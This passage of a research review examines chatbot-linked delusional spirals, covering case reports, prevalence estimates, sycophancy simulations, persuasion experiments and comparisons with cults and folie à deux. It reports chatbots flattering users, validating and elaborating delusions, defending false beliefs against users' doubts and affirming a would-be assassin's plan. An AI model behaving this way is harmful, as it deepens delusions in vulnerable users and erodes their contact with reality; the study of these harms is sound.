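*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers many more cases but has much less information about each. It analyses 185 reports that people sent through a form on the Human Line's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of clinicians read each report and judged that 102 described delusions. They agreed only moderately on this, perhaps because short accounts often left out how firmly the person held the belief.

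In 47 of the 102 reports, the person believed that the AI was conscious. Only 16 involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery like Brooks's. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 reports and persecutory ones in 35, a difference that Morrin and colleagues suggest might reflect sycophancy. This is plausible, since flattery is more likely to persuade people that they are important than that they have enemies. The clinicians found that the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 cases, though it may also have done so in others without this being reported.

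Only 86 of the 185 reports included a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and that ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on earlier conversations the same month. These changes could explain the timing, but so could the growth in chatbot use, which they also note. The Human Line began collecting these reports in August 2025, and people are probably more likely to report recent harm. The dates are therefore weak evidence that the update caused the harm.

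Most of these people were not new to chatbots. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. The accounts of people who drifted into strange convictions within days or weeks are consistent with this, because someone can use a chatbot uneventfully for a year before the conversation changes.

### Patients in psychiatric care

Hospital records include people who would never have contacted a support group. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) describe in full the Vanderbilt search that found 28 patients with AI-linked psychosis in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Seventeen of the 28, or 61%, were having their first psychotic episode. The search also identified two comparison groups of psychotic patients. The share in a first episode was 18% among 17 patients who had used AI harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes,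 and 29% among another 28 patients whose delusions involved AI but who had no record of using a chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference between the groups is large, but the groups are small. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger in a first episode of psychosis, which would make them more likely to record heavy chatbot use.

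Many of the 28 patients were new to psychosis, but 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before. The 61% is therefore not the share of patients who had been well until they used a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, led a similar search in Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that his team searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and by eating disorders. The notes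 of another 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

Neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots, so both searches could find only cases that a clinician happened to write down, and they almost certainly missed some. A note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT also does not show that ChatGPT made them worse, so the researchers had to infer from a few lines of text whether it had.

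Clinicians outside hospitals have seen cases too. The New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). One of them, a forensic psychiatrist, had evaluated in the previous year about 30 people facing violent felony charges. Chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking in two of those people before the crime.

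### How common are spirals?

No one knows how many people enter delusional spirals with chatbots. The newest company estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put this at 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the same rate would then give about 630,000 people.

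These numbers are alarming, but they include people with psychosis whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with their condition, so they don't measure how many users enter spirals. They may also include many people who are not ill. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to catch a useful share of rare cases will also produce some false alarms. The estimate of 0.07% is seven users in 10,000, so if the system wrongly flagged only three or four of every 10,000 healthy users, about half of the total would be mistakes. But the system might also miss someone like Brooks, who wrote about mathematics and encryption and did not obviously sound ill.

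Bergson and colleagues found AI-linked psychosis in 0.013% of patients receiving mental health care over a period of more than three years. They write that this figure converges with OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure is the share of all users in one week with psychosis or mania from any cause, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how common spirals are.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such attachment is probably closer to one of the usual ways people enter delusional spirals, but most of it may involve no false belief.

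### Who is vulnerable?

Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in Morrin and colleagues' reports, at 20%, just ahead of creativity or leisure and emotional support. Gemini classified at least five messages from 16 of Moore and colleagues' 19 users as being about feeling alone or cut off, and human raters mostly agreed with its classifications for this category. Loneliness also came up repeatedly in research on conspiracy communities. The chatbot studies cannot show whether these users were lonelier than other heavy users, or whether spending so much time with a chatbot had made them lonely.

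Many people use AI for company without coming to harm. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used it for social companionship and 52% of American teenagers said they did so regularly. The adult figure is the closer comparison because the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had a median age of 35. Even at 16%, using AI for companionship is far too common to cause delusions on its own.

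A history of mental illness seems to matter more. Morrin and colleagues found one in 32% of their reports, but this is an underestimate because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about it. Among people writing about themselves, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% had a psychotic disorder. These rates are high, though people with a diagnosis may also be more likely to see their experience as a mental health problem and report it. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026), Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues provisionally propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities and way of using a chatbot interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. If so, a conversation that is harmless for one person could be dangerous for another, or for the same person after a week without sleep.

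### Do chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or merely accompany them?

Showing that a chatbot caused a delusion requires knowing what would have happened without it, and most published cases have several other possible explanations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. When her parents took her to hospital, she also had a fever, was confused, and had not slept at all for a week.

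Sometimes the illness clearly came before the chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot cannot have caused his psychosis, but it may have made his treatment less effective, or he may have withdrawn into it because the treatment was not working.

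The cases that best support the claim that chatbots can cause psychosis involve people with no history of it. One is a 26-year-old woman whom Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe in *You're Not Crazy*. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* presents her case as evidence that chatbots can affect such people, but notes that she had several risk factors. The Danish student had fewer risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and had taken no drugs. Psychiatrists who read his whole chat log found that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions throughout, and concluded that it had helped cause his illness.

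They may well be right, but he was also under severe strain. Both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, another relative was dying, and he had a thesis to finish. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, and he might have become manic that spring even without a chatbot. We can learn from his log what ChatGPT contributed to his delusions, but not whether he would have stayed well without it.

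If chatbots often triggered psychosis in healthy people, there should by now be a visible rise in new patients, because hundreds of millions of people use them. Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, saw no such rise. This counts against a large effect, but any one clinician could easily miss a small one.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is correct as a standard of proof, but the evidence that they worsen it is considerably better than the evidence that they cause it. In most of the Vanderbilt cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and the chat logs show it agreeing with delusional ideas and adding to them. A psychiatrist would worry if a patient's friend did the same, even without a controlled trial. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists as an open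 question whether chatbots can trigger psychosis in someone with no mental health history, and notes that most published cases come from English-speaking, high-income settings. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and include their chat logs.

Such studies would still miss many people if they recruited only psychiatric patients. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 commentary by Morrin and other researchers, describes users whose "spiritual awakening" experiences with chatbots can be profoundly destabilising but are not recognised as mental illness. Brooks may be one of these users, if his therapist was right that he was not psychotic. In that case, his belief did not accompany or worsen an underlying illness, and ChatGPT's role in it is much harder to dismiss.

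## How agreement from a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

A delusional spiral can start with an ordinary exchange. A user mentions a hunch, and the chatbot affirms it and adds something, such as a name for the idea or a further consequence. The user takes the reply as a second opinion and writes the next message with a little more confidence. The chatbot generates its next reply from the conversation so far, which now includes the bolder message and its own earlier affirmation. Within nine days, Brooks's remark about mathematics had turned into a claim about a threat to modern encryption.

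The user mistakenly treats the chatbot's reply as a second opinion. A friend's agreement is evidence for an idea only if the friend would have objected to a bad one. A user can't easily tell from a single reply whether a chatbot would have objected, especially when the reply contains facts that the user can look up and confirm.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a local factory is secretly poisoning the water. A chatbot offers five true facts, each three times as likely if the factory is guilty as if it is innocent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds by three for each independent fact. The odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 243 to 99, so the person's belief rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and finally about 71%.

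The arithmetic is right for someone who has seen a fair sample of the facts. But if the chatbot looked only for supporting facts, and would have found five whether or not the factory was guilty, finding them is not evidence of guilt and the user should still be at 1%. Checking each fact would not reveal the error, because the problem is what the chatbot left out. Five equally strong facts on the other side would have brought the user back to 1%.

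### Chandra and colleagues' simulation

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues simulated this process over whole conversations. Their imaginary user considers a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being true. Each conversation has 100 rounds of four steps.

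1. **The user states an opinion.** The simulation picks it at random in proportion to the user's current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in about 70% of rounds.
2. **The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence.** Each has a three-in-five chance of pointing to the true answer and a two-in-five chance of pointing to the false one.
3. **The chatbot reports one piece.** An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim would most increase the user's belief in the opinion they just stated, even if the claim is false. The sycophancy rate, written π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic.
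4. **The user updates by Bayes' rule.** The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of getting that report if the answer were true. In the basic version, the user works this out as though every reply were impartial.

With these numbers, each report multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false answer by 1.5. The user passes 99% confidence in the false answer once the reports supporting it outnumber those opposing it by twelve. If the user reaches 99% at any point in the conversation, Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral.

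Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and clearly more common at a rate of 10%, and they occurred in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Fully sycophantic replies carried no information about the world, and users became certain of whichever answer they favoured early on. The chatbot was not programmed to promote either answer. The researchers also tested a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It caused fewer spirals at every rate above zero because its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

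Chandra and colleagues then tested two possible remedies. The first was a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could still choose which piece to report. Spirals became less common, but still increased with the sycophancy rate. The second was a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was, while also working out the answer to the original question. This made spirals much less common. They were still more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, but declined at higher rates because the flattery became easy to detect. When the researchers combined the remedies, they found that an informed user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that reported only true evidence than to one that could invent it. They suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects facts than when it makes them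 up.

The paper's title is a little misleading about the basic version, in which the "ideal" user starts with a false belief about the chatbot. The result for informed users is more surprising, and it fits some real cases. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe.

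However, the simulated user has no family, search engine or other source of evidence besides the chatbot. A starting belief of 50% is also far too high for most of the ideas people have come to believe in delusional spirals. Chandra and colleagues say that a lower starting belief makes spirals rarer without changing the overall pattern. Their simulation shows that selective agreement could be enough to mislead a careful reasoner, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

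### Do people respond like the simulated user?

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guessed the rule behind them. A chatbot then gave two more examples, and participants could revise their guess after each one. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel that they were right, although the example fits the real rule equally well.

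When participants tried to find the rule behind a puzzle using examples from an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found it, and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When the examples came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. The ordinary chatbot's examples were valid, so people became more confident in wrong answers without being told anything false. But nothing was at stake in the puzzle, and the chatbot may have been continuing an obvious pattern rather than deferring to the user. More people in the group given random numbers also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating.

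Requiring accuracy may help more in practice than these results suggest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Chatbots that argued for the theory raised belief substantially, but instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened this effect. Perhaps false conspiracy theories usually have too few true facts in their favour to sustain a persuasive conversation.

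In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy using people's own quarrels, in which they have much more at stake. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Then 800 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written scenario.

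Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". In one of the scenario experiments, people who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. This supports the feedback account's claim that users mistake agreement for independent evidence. Another group of participants believed the same advice came from a human. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

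People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again, which is what "dependence" in the paper's title refers to. Cheng and colleagues measured this intention after a single exchange and did not track whether participants came back.

Their experiments had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from disapproving chatbots making people less sure of themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did compare sycophantic advice with no advice, and its results are the best evidence against a simple version of the feedback account. In the study, 1,510 people faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised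 supported the participant's leaning.

People who leaned in opposite directions nevertheless ended up with closer views after chatting than those who had no chat, by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in answers. A more flattering chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people's views further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the rest. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push people's views further apart.

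Ordinary sycophancy in a short chat does not seem to make people more extreme in ordinary decisions. It could still do so in a spiral, where the user has much less to learn from the rest of the reply. A chatbot can offer useful points about investing, but few in favour of a theory of numbers the user has just made up. A three-minute chat also leaves little time for the chatbot's replies to build on one another.

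### How a conversation sustains a delusion

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation responds only to the user's latest opinion, but a real chatbot's earlier replies also affect what it writes next. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues had described. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades as the conversation goes on. They estimated this influence along four pathways.

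| Pathway | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life, in messages from the side influenced | Typical effect on the odds that a message is delusional |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times higher |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times higher |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times higher |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times higher |

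A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer and had a larger total effect than any other pathway. Once high, this influence tended to stay high for up to 17 more chatbot messages, compared with four for the user's influence on the chatbot. The statistical model fitted the logs much less well when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This suggests that the chatbots affected how the delusions developed, rather than merely echoing them.

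If they are right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that no longer flattered the user could still continue a delusion because doing so would be consistent with what it had already written. Developers train language models to produce likely continuations of a text, so a conversation full of excitement about a discovery is likely to continue with more excitement.

The evidence for this has several weaknesses. The chatbots' influence on themselves had a similar strength and half-life to the users' influence on themselves, so much of the difference in their total effect probably arose because the chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages and the users in only 15%. Messages about the same topic also tend to resemble one another even when none influences the next, and a worsening illness could affect a whole conversation. The labelling model's input included the three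 messages before the one being labelled, which may have made neighbouring labels too similar. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that patterns over time cannot prove causation, but deliberately drawing people into delusions to test it would be unethical.

A chatbot's sycophancy seems to depend more on what the earlier text in a conversation reveals about the user than on how long that text is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes tests of 14 models with different kinds of text placed before a question. Long technical material slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while a one-paragraph profile matching the person asking the question raised it by 7 percentage points. The increase was smaller when a lot of other text came between the profile and the question.

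Stored memory can bring such a profile into every new conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that memory profiles were associated with 45% more agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% more in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% more in GPT 4.1 Mini. Past conversations themselves had much smaller effects in these three models, at 12%, 2% and 4%. GPT 5.1 showed no increase, so memory does not have to make a chatbot more agreeable. When it does, a user who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion may not get one. The tests measured only the models' replies, so they cannot show how much memory affects what users believe.

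### Following the user and pushing against them

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether weeks of using a trusted but biased chatbot would change people's beliefs. The 3,160 participants had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

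The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. On a broader measure of attitudes, the effect was just large enough to detect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, since it raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the lack of opportunities cannot be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. People apparently find it easy to ignore brief remarks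 in a conversation about something else.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's maker would struggle to change users' opinions without their noticing. It is much weaker evidence about spirals, because someone in a spiral chooses the subject and may discuss little else for weeks. Velez and colleagues also tested a chatbot that opposed users' views, not one that agreed. Their participants were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Cheng and colleagues' participants had the opposite reaction to a chatbot that took their side.

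A single conversation with a chatbot often changes people's minds more when the chatbot disagrees with them than when it agrees. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people trusted an opposing chatbot less than a reinforcing one but shifted their opinions more after talking to it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots instructed to weaken people's political views reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, while chatbots instructed to strengthen them had no corresponding effect.

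Rathje and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, based on three experiments with 3,285 people. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in those experiments had no effect, and that models changed attitudes only when explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the reverse, and then only sometimes. People with settled political views have probably already heard most of the arguments for their side. Agreement could strengthen a new hunch much more, because a hunch starts with hardly any arguments behind it.

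Agreement also makes people want to continue talking. Brooks kept returning to a chatbot that encouraged him. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 2,000 people rated their conversations with political chatbots. They were most satisfied, and most willing to have a similar discussion again, when the chatbot represented their own side and agreed with them. An opposing chatbot may be more persuasive per conversation, but a user who dislikes it can stop after the first one.

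A chatbot that has agreed with a false belief can also defend it when the user begins to doubt it. This happened when Brooks asked for reality checks, and when one of the users in Moore and colleagues' logs raised contrary evidence. By then each user had spent a long time in a conversation that treated the belief as true, and the trust built by the chatbot's agreement gave its arguments an advantage. None of these experiments tested the effect of a chatbot first agreeing with a user and then arguing against the user's doubts.

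## Where the comparison between a group and a chatbot holds and where it fails

People who join groups and people who enter delusional spirals have a good deal in common. Many were lonely or at a turning point, came to feel important, and stopped listening to relatives who doubted them. These similarities suggest an argument from analogy:

1. Groups draw people in and hold them by performing certain functions, such as agreeing with them, giving them status and separating them from critics.
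2. Chatbots perform the same functions in delusional spirals.
3. Therefore, what protects people against groups should also protect them against delusional spirals.

We can conclude that a protection carries over from groups to chatbots only if it works by weakening a function that chatbots also perform. A close friend outside a group can give a recruit a second opinion, and could do the same for a chatbot user. A fellow member who admits doubts may also help the recruit, but a chatbot user has no fellow members. So we need to know which of these functions chatbots perform, and whether they perform them the way groups do.

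### Functions that chatbots share with groups

Groups and chatbots are most alike in how they validate a person. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a Rolling Stone interview with a teacher whose partner of seven years had started using ChatGPT to organise his day. Within four or five weeks he was listening to it over her. She said it would tell him everything he said was "beautiful, cosmic, groundbreaking".

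The philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) explains in *Hallucinating with AI* that such agreement is powerful because people rely on one another to check what is real. When Osler hears ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A chatbot seems to offer the same check, but it has only the user's description to go on. When Osler asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother or instructing a lawyer. A fellow believer in a group is biased, but has at least seen some of the world independently.

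Chatbots also tell users they are special. One called the teacher's partner a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". Flat-earthers told researchers about a similar feeling of importance, but only a few members of a group can be close to its leader. A chatbot can tell any number of users that each of them is uniquely gifted, because they don't see one another's conversations.

Osler thinks chatbots are especially seductive because their fluent answers, which draw on a vast amount of human writing, seem authoritative and objective, while their warmth makes agreement feel like support from another person. Seeming intelligent may matter more than seeming human, since Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious. But that study used general knowledge questions, where expertise should count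 most, and a user asking whether they have a destiny may respond differently.

This authority is less secure than a leader's. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to reverse their position too readily when a user objects, although Brooks's requests for a reality check had no such effect. A user who dislikes a chatbot's persona can also give it new instructions or start again, which Moon's followers could not do with him.

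A spiral can give the user a mission, as groups do. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, the would-be assassin at Windsor Castle whom Torous also describes. Chail told "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin, and asked whether it still loved him. It replied, "Absolutely I do." Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Osler quotes Eugen Bleuler, who wrote that none of the "Generals" among his patients had ever tried to act like one. She suggests that Sarai's replies may have made Chail's private belief feel like a shared reality, and so helped turn it into action. She calls this speculative, and it is hard to test on one man who was also depressed and hearing voices. Chail also brought the plan to the chatbot himself, whereas in a high-control group somebody else usually sets the tasks and checks that members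 do them.

The comparison is weaker for private language. A group's stock phrases identify insiders and cut short arguments between them. Some chatbot users also develop codes and rituals, but there are no other insiders to recognise because the user is the only person in the conversation. There is little evidence that these codes stop users from doubting in the way Lifton thought loaded language did.

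Isolation also works differently. A chatbot can't move a user into a shared house or fill their day with work for the group, although its replies can disparage the user's relatives and the conversation can take up most of the night. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that a chatbot can also hide the isolation. Someone losing touch with other people's reality would normally feel alone, which is a warning that something is wrong. A chatbot that seems to share the user's world may remove that warning. They call the result "existential drift", a gradual change in what a person finds real and ordinary, which need not involve delusion. They acknowledge that this is speculative too, and nobody has yet measured it.

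The surveillance and punishment found in groups have no real counterpart with a chatbot. A chat log may contain more of a user's secrets than most groups obtain through confession, but nobody reads it to look for disloyalty. A user who closes the chat also doesn't face the stream of missed calls and abuse that can follow leaving a group.

Leaving a chatbot can still hurt. In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) argue that a user who has become attached can feel that stopping means abandoning someone. They compare the user's position to a double bind, in which a person receives two messages and cannot satisfy one without violating the other. Their example is a child whose parent asks for a hug while visibly pulling away. A chatbot replies in ways that invite trust and disclosure, but it sometimes says that it has no feelings. A user who accepts this has to give up much of what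 the conversation meant.

Some users explain the statements away instead. In an exchange that Brosnahan and Lipińska present as typical, the chatbot mentions that it follows guidelines, and the user concludes that it must be "restricted" in what it can say. The soldier in Lofland and Stark's study similarly treated his mother's criticism as a test of faith. A missionary taught him that interpretation, whereas the chatbot user reaches theirs without a missionary's help.

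### What a chatbot lacks

Osler does not think chatbots are unique, because she regards cults and conspiracy communities as shared delusions too. But she thinks chatbots are worse in several ways. In Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), she says she has no "cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket", but does carry Claude. Finding people who share an odd belief usually takes effort or bad luck, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour and adapts to whatever the user already thinks.

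She also points out that people who reinforce someone's distorted belief have jobs, relatives and opinions of their own, and some of these will sooner or later conflict with the belief. With a chatbot, the user is always at the centre of the conversation. Nielsen and Osler therefore describe a conspiracy group as a real community with atypical beliefs, and say that a user alone with a chatbot could end up in a "self-world".

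The difference between a group and a chatbot also affects what a person comes to believe. Members of a group have to settle on a doctrine that most of them can accept, so few get exactly the story they would have chosen. A chatbot's replies can fit one person's hopes and grievances in every detail. Followers can also discover that a leader's conduct contradicts the doctrine, for example if the leader preaches poverty but buys a second house. A chatbot has no private conduct to discover, so the user can only notice mistakes and contradictions in what it writes.

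However, Osler's points do not establish the claim in the Nautilus headline. The interview gives no figures for how many people join cults or develop psychosis with a chatbot, and we can't infer from easy access how often it leads to harm. Hundreds of millions of people have a chatbot on their phone, and most of them evidently do not lose touch with reality.

Several of the differences also make chatbots less dangerous than groups. Lofland and Stark's converts adopted the opinions of new friends in the group. A chatbot user has no such friends to influence them or to lose by leaving, and no leader will notice that they are wavering and send someone to talk to them. But the lack of peers also has a disadvantage, because group members quarrel, gossip and leave, and any of them might give another member a reason to reconsider.

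### Is a spiral a shared delusion between two?

Other researchers compare a chatbot spiral to folie à deux, or "madness of two", in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to someone close to them, typically while the pair are cut off from people who might correct it. The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described it in 1877. Current diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder.

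Dohnány and colleagues call the feedback loop between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies "technological folie à deux." To illustrate it, they had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. In 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No human took part, so the simulation shows only how this model responds to paranoid text.

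Nielsen and Osler think the comparison is more figurative than accurate, since a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues would accept this, as they use words like "belief" only as shorthand for the role a chatbot plays. More practically, the comparison doesn't show which party started the delusion. ChatGPT's replies supplied much of Brooks's delusion, while Chail already had his own and Sarai's replies agreed with it.

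The answer affects what separation can achieve. Psychiatrists traditionally separated the two people in the hope that the one who had picked up the delusion would lose it, while the one who had it first still needed treatment. By the same reasoning, someone like Brooks might recover quickly once away from the chatbot, but someone like Chail would still be ill. After two people are separated, either can seek out the other, whereas a chatbot takes no further part once the user stops writing, though the user can start again at any time.

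Brosnahan and Lipińska draw a further contrast with the human pair. A friend's disagreement carries weight because it puts the friendship at risk. A chatbot can refuse or correct a user but has nothing to lose, so they argue that users experience its resistance as a procedure and carry on. This is too strong as a general claim. Gemini had nothing at stake when its reply helped Brooks escape from ChatGPT's story, and the single openly persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment shifted opinions considerably. The argument is more convincing when the user is already attached to the chatbot, because the user then has a reason to attribute its denials to outside restrictions.

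### Can design for engagement stand in for intent?

The word "cult" suggests a leader who wants something from the followers, such as money, labour or obedience. A chatbot has no such aim, as even people who use the word tend to admit. The host of *Part Two*, a podcast episode subtitled "How AI Chatbots Became Cult Leaders", says that chatbots recreate cult dynamics "inadvertently", in a random, automated way.

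Chatbot companies do have aims. Nielsen and Osler argue that chatbots are not neutral tools, because companies choose their tone, persona, memory and responsiveness. A company that optimises these for engagement, knowing that flattery and attachment bring users back, is making a decision that could affect those users' mental health.

Events in August 2025 give this some support. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, users protested. The company brought GPT-4o back almost immediately, according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*, and made GPT-5 friendlier within weeks, according to Nielsen and Osler. Osler told Nautilus that we should be very cynical about trusting companies to reduce sycophancy when they also have to think about profits. But OpenAI had first tried to reduce it and reversed course because customers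 demanded the old model, which looks more like a business giving in to demand than a leader tightening control.

A company's commercial design choices can stand in for intent when judging responsibility, but they are a poor substitute when predicting how a chatbot will behave. A company that knows its product harms some users, and could change it, is responsible for the harm even if it never wanted anyone to become deluded. But a leader who wants to keep a particular member will look for that person's weak points and try something else if the first attempt fails. A company trying to increase use makes changes that affect millions of people at once, and may not know that a given user is in trouble. It gains nothing from the particular delusion and may be sued over it, so it could agree to make its product more willing to contradict users, whereas few cult leaders would agree to a similar change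 in their teaching.

### Spiralism

In the spring of 2025, some Reddit users began announcing that they had "awakened" a conscious being in ChatGPT and trying to help others do the same. They seemed to have the peers and the doctrine that other chatbot users lack. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the software engineer Adele Lopez (2025) called the doctrine spiralism, after a symbol that recurred in the chatbots' messages. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts by hand and pieced together a typical history, but warned that the timing varied a lot and the stages could come in a different order.

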